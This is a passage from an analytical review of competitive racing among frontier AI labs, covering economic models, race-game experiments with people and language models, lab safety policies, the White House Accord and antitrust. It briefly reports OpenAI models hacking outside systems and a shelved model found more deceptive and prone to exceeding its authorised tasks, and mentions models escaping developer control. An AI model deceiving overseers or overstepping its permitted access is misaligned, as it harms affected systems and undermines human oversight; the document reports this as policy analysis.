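AI Futures Project would therefore require labs to publish only their safety research. If a lab secretly used its safety compute to improve its models' capabilities, it would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. But a lab that had to publish everything might avoid using its best models and code in safety experiments, which would make the research less useful. For this reason, the proposal starts with 5% of compute and allows some redactions.

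### Whether delay reduces danger

All these models assume that going faster adds danger. At the racing pace, an extra month in Gan's model lowers cumulative hazard by 10.8 percentage points through better safety knowledge, but raises it by 2.6 points because the labs spend longer running dangerous systems. The net reduction is about 8 points.

If labs learned nothing about safety during the extra time, delay would only do harm, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would choose it. If the takeoff period lasted nine months instead of 18, with the same total danger, the harm from an extra month would rise to 6.4 points and the net benefit would fall below 5.

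Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Gan's figure comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that outside risk assessments and a limit on risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. The case for slowing down is strongest when researchers have specific experiments to run in the extra time and can run them on existing models.

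### Whether safety work slows a lab down

Safety and capability research use the same chips and often the same people, so more of one can mean less of the other. *Information Hazards in AI Races* treats this trade-off as inherent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that competing countries will cut alignment work to the minimum, but only if that work slows capability growth.

That condition doesn't always hold. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some policies would reduce risk without much effect on innovation.

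Where safety and capability research overlap, a lab has a commercial reason to do safety research, but that research may also speed up the race. Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs put more into capability, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its compute for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to about 4%. Safety audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, therefore don't remove the reward for racing.

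The work that conflicts most clearly with speed is work that might delay a release, such as long tests of a finished model.

### What being first is worth

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several rewards for being first, including market share, the best staff and data, and influence over industry standards. If these rewards are smaller than labs believe, κ or π is smaller and the labs have less reason to race. If κ were half as large, the three labs in Gan's model would spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, the takeoff period would last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

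Today's market offers some support for a lower estimate of the value of being first. Frontier models on OpenRouter soon lose revenue share to newer ones, so releasing one a month early brings only a temporary gain. But an AI that could do most of its maker's research might let the leader pull further ahead, so sales of current models are a poor guide to the value of building such an AI first.

Labs act on what they believe winning is worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier developers think winning could decide humanity's future, and that predictions of their behaviour should take this into account. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that people who favour racing overestimate what the winner gains, underestimate the risks and neglect the alternatives. If lab leaders accepted that argument, they would slow down even if the technology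 and the market stayed the same.

A lab's choice of speed also depends on what it believes about its rivals. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe doesn't affect when each competitor acts, because it does the same damage whoever causes it. This assumes that one competitor's restraint wouldn't make the catastrophe less likely. In Gan's model, each lab adds danger of its own, so restraint reduces the risk somewhat. A lab leader who says that "someone else will build it anyway" is assuming that restraint wouldn't help, which is much more convincing when a rival is a month behind than when it is two years behind.

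### Customers who pay for reliability, and liability

Customers may prefer a reliable product to an early one. A bank that wants AI agents to handle payments has good reason to wait a month for a system that makes fewer costly mistakes. This preference lowers κ in Gan's condition, because a lab loses fewer customers by arriving later with a safer model. If labs won as many customers by being cautious as by being fast, κ would be zero. The three labs would then use 0.33% of their compute for capability research and take 55 months, fairly close to the result of a common rule.

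*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* agrees that fierce competition should lead labs to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect catastrophic risks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that customers or the fear of regulation can make safety profitable, but warns that a race distorts the calculation. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether it has a one in a thousand chance of helping to cause a disaster, and most of the victims would be other people.

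Liability can make a racing lab more willing to slow down for safety. In Gan's model, a lab that counts only its own losses from a catastrophe accepts a month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 points. If the lab also had to pay for the other two labs' losses, a 2.75-point cut would be enough. Labs would then spend about 3% of their compute on capability research, the takeoff period would last about 37 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a developer facing a safe rival also does better by playing safe once unsafe play carries more than about a 51.5% chance of losing its winnings.

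For liability alone to match the common rule, each of Gan's three labs would have to expect damages of more than ten times the labs' combined value. No lab could pay that, and a bankrupt company pays only what it has left. Liability can therefore make labs much more careful about accidents they would survive, but it gives them little extra reason to avoid one that would destroy them. Compulsory insurance would make labs pay for some of the risk in advance, but insurers have no past catastrophes to base prices on, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them too.

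## Whether competition has reduced caution in practice

In the formal models, rivals take fewer precautions than they would if they decided jointly. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction with volunteers and language models, and in a scientific field where teams race to publish. The AI companies' conduct is more relevant but harder to interpret, because a company that rushes or delays a release usually has several reasons.

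### A race between volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired up online volunteers and asked each to run an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. They also earned points in each round:

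| Player's choice | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds they had played unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

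These rules make some unsafe play very attractive. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who does the same can expect 6.8 points even with the 90% maximum, compared with 5.4 for always playing safe.

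Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The predictions failed. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, both groups played unsafe about 56% of the time. Players who took bigger gambles in a separate test were no more likely to play unsafe. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, played unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond to risk when the difference was large.

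The two researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a player would play unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival had done so. An increase of that size would turn an even chance of playing unsafe into a chance of about 65%.

This finding depends on the method. A simpler analysis gives odds 2.3 times as high. The type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, gives odds only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could explain that result (p = 0.057).

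The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is even weaker. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just played unsafe, those further ahead were no more careful.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks with a competitor than without one. Its setbacks also hurt only the winner, whereas the formal models describe a disaster that harms everyone. The experiment does suggest that recklessness can spread from one competitor to another, as expected if each is willing to be careful only while the other is.

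### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had each of seven language models play the same game against itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. The table compares four of the models with the human players. Its last column shows the share of the total weight that a statistical model places on the rival's previous move when predicting each choice.

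| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight on the rival's previous move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |

Three Gemini models played unsafe between 73% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe nearly as often as the humans on average but hardly reacted to its rival. The 43% figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model played unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Both players did the same, so the rival's previous move mostly reflected the level of risk.

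The models' instructions had a much larger effect than any feature of the race. When the researchers described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious, unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

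It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Newer models may do better. Pham and colleagues treat all their results as exploratory, and the results are poor evidence of how people who run AI companies behave.

### Scientists who race to publish

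Better evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, and teams usually can't see how much progress their rivals have made. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores are an objective measure of careful work, which AI safety lacks.

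In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used information available before each project began to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

The promising projects were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely than the unpromising ones to end up in a race between teams, which implies rates of roughly 11% and 7%. Teams finished the promising projects more than two months faster, but the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical structure from a promising project was worse than about three quarters of those from unpromising projects.

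Most of the promising projects still had no rival working on the same structure at the same time. If competition caused the drop in quality, it must have done so mostly through fear of a possible rival. AI labs might likewise hurry because they fear a competing model that doesn't exist yet.

These figures compare promising projects with unpromising ones, so the differences might arise because promising proteins are harder to study, not because more scientists compete over them. Hill and Stein checked this in three ways. They adjusted for the complexity of each structure, which barely changed the results. They also looked at government-funded groups whose mission was to cover many kinds of protein. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, and their promising projects lost less quality. Finally, Hill and Stein ran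 a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists expected. Those who expected more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The survey measured what scientists said they would do, and the government-funded groups may have differed in other ways. Together, though, the checks are good evidence that competition speeds up research and makes it less careful.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, but this cost more than it would have for the first team to take longer. Hill and Stein estimate that roughly 19,000 to 55,000 structures have been repeated since 1971, at about $120,000 each, for a total of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. A wider range of cost assumptions gives a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

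AI developers can also correct many mistakes after release, for example by retraining a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but they could not repair a catastrophe this way. However, a lab that releases a faulty product can lose customers, while a scientist who publishes a poor structure first still gets most of the credit. Companies may therefore be more careful than scientists about faults that customers notice.

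### Shorter tests and late safety reports

In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in new models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

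Both explanations could be true. A company without rivals would also automate its tests, but it could spend the time saved looking for less obvious dangers. OpenAI apparently used much of the time it saved to release models sooner, which makes competition a plausible cause, although it also wanted revenue.

Companies have also released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. Late or missing reports are weaker signs of haste than short tests, because a lab can finish its tests and still be slow to write them up. Neither company gave competition as a reason. But outsiders couldn't check the tests when people started using the models.

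A more serious allegation came in September 2026. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI was less careful than some of its staff wanted. Executives might have ignored the warnings to keep up with Anthropic, but they might also have thought the warnings were wrong or the fixes cost too much.

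### Safety policies that mention rivals

The companies' written policies give more direct evidence, because some list competition as a reason to lower safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

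OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on one model protect people less when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for misuse, since a criminal needs only one unguarded model, but much weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds a danger of its own. Under the clause, one careless company could also lead others to lower their standards, much as unsafe moves spread between the volunteers. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy contained a similar exception in a footnote.

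Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its 2023 commitments to pause training unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones set the pace.

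Competition was therefore an important reason by Anthropic's own account, but not the only one. The company also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Some of these problems would remain even if Anthropic had no competitors. The company also has an incentive to emphasize competition, because blaming rivals makes it look better than admitting that a pause would cost too much money.

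In Gan's model, one lab's restraint still achieves about a quarter of what a rule for all labs would, so the model only partly supports Anthropic's argument. The argument is stronger if the lab that slows down would have used its lead to make everyone safer.

The decision also damaged Anthropic's reputation among some safety researchers. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the decision in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In the statement, the group also accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

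### Releases that companies held back

Competition has not always stopped companies from being cautious. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

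Shelving the model hurt OpenAI commercially, because its main rival was preparing a new model and frontier models earn much of their revenue in their first weeks. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited at most about seven weeks for a newer model. OpenAI might well have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales, because businesses don't want an AI agent with access to their files and accounts to go beyond its instructions, and another incident would have been especially embarrassing after the hacking of outside systems.

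In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. These organisations used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

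Earlier estimates of how quickly frontier models lose revenue share imply that an eight-week delay could cost about 44% of a model's earnings. Anthropic probably lost much less, because the selected organisations could use the model in the meantime and a company that is months ahead can wait without losing many customers. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model. Its stated reason for the delay is still credible, since it used the time to help defenders and then added safeguards.

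Both companies delayed release, but they didn't have to slow their research to do so. Staff could keep using the models internally, and the labs could start training the next ones. The two cases are good evidence that competition doesn't force companies to release every model as soon as it is ready. But without rivals, the companies might have been more careful and waited longer than two months.

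### What Anthropic and OpenAI told investors

A draft of Anthropic's prospectus leaked in September 2026. Basu reports that it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every serious risk in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of caution. But it shows that investors bought shares knowing that the company considered the danger real.

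In a November 10 amendment to its public S-1, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI itself has accelerated. It based that judgment "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Its shares began trading nine days later.

Anthropic told investors that development was speeding up in a way that counts as a warning sign under its own policy, and it went ahead with its share sale. Meeting the threshold didn't commit it to stop, so the sale wasn't necessarily reckless. But the sale gave it more money for compute and its shareholders a stake in continued growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission against profit and aren't legally required to go as fast as shareholders want.

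OpenAI said it would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay may protect it from shareholders who demand a new model every quarter, though private investors also expect returns. It also lets OpenAI keep its accounts secret for longer, which would help it compete with Anthropic.

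### Why the labs have not slowed down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*.

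Both statements are compatible with continuing to race. Hassabis was answering a question that assumed away the main difficulty, which is knowing whether every competitor has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping together also works for more than two firms if each can immediately see when another stops, so having several labs wouldn't by itself make a joint pause impossible.

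Amodei was talking mainly about China, whose developers were building similar technology and would not be bound by an agreement among American labs. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the problem would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could solve it. This argument makes his position consistent with his company's conduct, but it also lets an American lab put off restraint until a foreign policy it doesn't control succeeds.

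Money is another obstacle to slowing down. Anthropic owes tens of billions of dollars a year for compute whether or not it develops better models. A joint slowdown in research wouldn't cancel those bills, but it would free chips to serve customers. If no rival could offer a better model, each lab might also keep its customers for longer. A shared limit on research could therefore be easier for a lab to afford than pausing alone.

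Executives could make their support for a joint slowdown more believable by letting outsiders verify how much compute their labs use for capability research, even before any agreement exists.

### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, after a series of safety failures. It is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and Trump called it "morally binding". Under the one-page text, each company is to set up four layers of control:

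1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text contains no penalties or limit on the speed of development, and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. It adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

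In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much compute to use for capability research and has the same reasons to hurry as before.

In the model, the labs respond to audits by racing harder, though one might expect audits to lead to more safety research. If they had to use a quarter of their compute for safety, they would use the rest for capability research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, so the accord could make development safer without slowing it. Even if the four layers became law, each lab would still set its own speed.

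Gan's model leaves out one way audits could cause delay. An auditor or board committee might find a serious fault and persuade the company to hold back a model, as OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. That would slow releases, and perhaps research too if the company moved staff to fix the fault. The prediction is therefore more convincing for research than for releases. The audits could also build trust between labs if the companies shared the results, but the accord lets them decide whether to share.

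### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

Competition law aims to stop rivals from making agreements that leave customers worse off, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could do that. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

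The subscribers would need evidence that competitors actually agreed, and American courts usually don't accept similar public statements as enough. They would also have to show harm, but there is little sign that the companies have slowed down, and METR found that Anthropic had sped up. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust case can owe customers three times their losses. A company facing that risk may be told by its lawyers to stop executives from discussing the subject.

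Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs talk to each other about safety. Altman objected that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Each lab can indeed test its own models, publish its safety research and delay a release without consulting anybody, so antitrust law can't explain why a lab doesn't slow down on its own. It better explains the lack of a joint limit on research, because the companies would have to discuss exactly what each will do.

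Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). There are good reasons to be cautious about exemptions. In 1969 the US government accused the large carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on a public problem. The companies settled the case. AI labs allowed to discuss the pace of research could similarly agree to postpone expensive improvements, or use the meetings to learn about each other's prices and products.

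Courts have also been unwilling to accept safety as a defence. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. An AI lab that defended a slowdown by arguing that competition itself was dangerous would face much the same objection.

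Existing law can permit less ambitious cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that calls for weighing the benefits and harms of joint research and standards development case by case. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities could fit this approach fairly well, but a plain agreement to do less research would fit poorly. The regular meetings in the White House Accord may themselves raise antitrust concerns.

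A waiver that covered only talks would remove a legal risk, but it would provide no inspectors or penalties to make companies keep their promises. Congress could deal with both problems by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with their rivals. Congress would still have to decide what to do about developers in China.
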